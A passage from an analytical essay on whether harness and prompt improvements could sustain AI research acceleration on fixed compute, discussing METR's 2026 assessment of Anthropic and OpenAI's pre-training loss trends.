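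The history of training research gives the sceptics some support. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain in training efficiency to changes whose value grew with scale, and Sanderson and colleagues reached a similar view. On a fixed stock of chips, these changes would stop gaining value, and researchers might miss new ones in small tests. One exception is the Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting weights during training, which came out of a public contest to train a small model quickly on eight chips. Developers later used it in large models such as Kimi K2. This dispute is about research on training, however, so prompts and harnesses have to be considered separately.

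### What is different about training-free research

Compute should limit research on harnesses less than research on pre-training. Researchers can test a harness on the model that will use it, so they don't have to predict a large model's behavior from a small one's. Results can arrive in hours, and AI systems already run the whole loop of automated harness search. In the formula, this would put ρ closer to zero.

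The tests still use inference compute, which the AI researchers also run on. The careful comparison of two harnesses described earlier took 3,200 runs of a million tokens each. If an AI researcher uses 10 million tokens a day, that comparison used as many tokens as the researcher would in 320 days.

The result of the research can also make labour scarcer. Whitfill and Wu write the number of AI researchers as

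A · K_inf / c,

where K_inf is the inference compute available, A the efficiency of the algorithms and c the compute each AI researcher needs. A harness that makes every AI researcher use ten times as many tokens cuts their number to a tenth, and they would have to become far more useful to make up for it. On a fixed stock, a harness that saves tokens may be worth more than one that raises scores. Kapoor and colleagues found prompts that cut GPT-3.5's running cost by 53% at similar accuracy on one set of questions. If research work allowed the same saving, the same chips could run about twice as many AI researchers. With the compute for experiments unchanged, the formula then gives a pace about 1.4 times as fast, whether ρ is 0 or −0.2.

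Another problem is that a gain from a harness compounds only if it makes AI better at AI research. A harness that is better at customer service or legal work does not help the next round of research. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent built around language models, is a modest example of a gain that helps research. It found ways to cut a language model's training time by 1%, though halving it would take about 70 successive savings of that size. AlphaEvolve also shows that a harness can contribute to progress by improving training, in which case the gain appears in the weights of the next model.

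If compute stopped growing but prompting, harnesses and training methods kept improving at their estimated rates, prompting and harnesses would account for about a quarter of the remaining progress on a logarithmic scale. The 2024 forecasting formula puts growth from prompting and harnesses at about 2.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI guesses 10-fold for better training methods. Epoch AI's range for training methods is 2-fold to 50-fold, which would put the share for prompting and harnesses between 18% and 55%. Even a quarter is probably too high, because the 2.3-fold rate depends on extra inference compute that a fixed stock couldn't keep supplying.

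### Anthropic's faster progress in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed look at where recent progress comes from. METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

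METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. This is weaker support for Davidson's argument than it seems, because compute was still growing quickly and the acceleration doesn't show what would happen on a fixed stock. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year.

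*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much extra labour the speed-up implies. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and ρ is 0, the boost to labour must be the square of that increase, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because the easy ideas are found first, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

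Tripling the pace takes 9 times the labour if ρ is 0, 12 times if it is −0.2 and 22 times if it is −0.4. The speed-up and the staff's estimate are both too uncertain to rule out any of these values. Their predictions differ greatly only at speeds that nobody has yet observed.

Compute for experiments may also explain more of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Labour then accounts for 55% of the part METR attributes to AI, which reduces AI's share from 80% to 44%. This argument assumes that Anthropic did expand research compute that much. In the same model, a tenfold boost to labour makes progress ten times as fast if compute keeps up,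 but only 3.5 times as fast if compute is fixed.

None of this isolates the contribution of harnesses. A better harness could raise a model's benchmark scores directly, or it could make AI researchers more productive and so improve training. METR's public figures don't separate these effects, or even the stages of training. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw separate data on pre-training and reinforcement learning, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

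METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that forecast is for a company that expects to keep adding chips.

### The fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss

OpenAI's figures are easier to interpret because they exclude harnesses. They give the loss of 13 base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code, measured without tools or a control loop and before reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Better harnesses could have contributed to the steeper fall only indirectly, by helping the people and AI systems that improved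 the training.

The flat part of the curve is more informative about the other methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. OpenAI evidently got a lot of ability out of base models of similar quality. But most of the known methods in that period involved reinforcement learning, so the flat curve sets only a loose upper limit on what harnesses added. Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges the test sample is small.

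Three of Epoch AI's four measures of progress showed acceleration. The fourth, which did not, gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Tools and harnesses may therefore have driven the acceleration in the other three. Epoch AI instead suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks like those in the fourth. The data fit both explanations equally well.

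The steep fall since February may not show what fixed compute allows either. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute within a few months. If so, part of the fall came from using more compute.

Benchmark scores have not shown a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, the scores might not yet reflect some of what pre-training added in 2026, and later post-training or better harnesses could bring it out.

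Pachocki thinks other methods mostly make use of intelligence that comes from pre-training, and proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss. Such a limit would block one of Davidson's routes and show where developers put their effort instead. In Lorica's account of Anthropic's reply, developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could use the time to find better ways to train. Reinforcement learning and better training methods both still change the weights.
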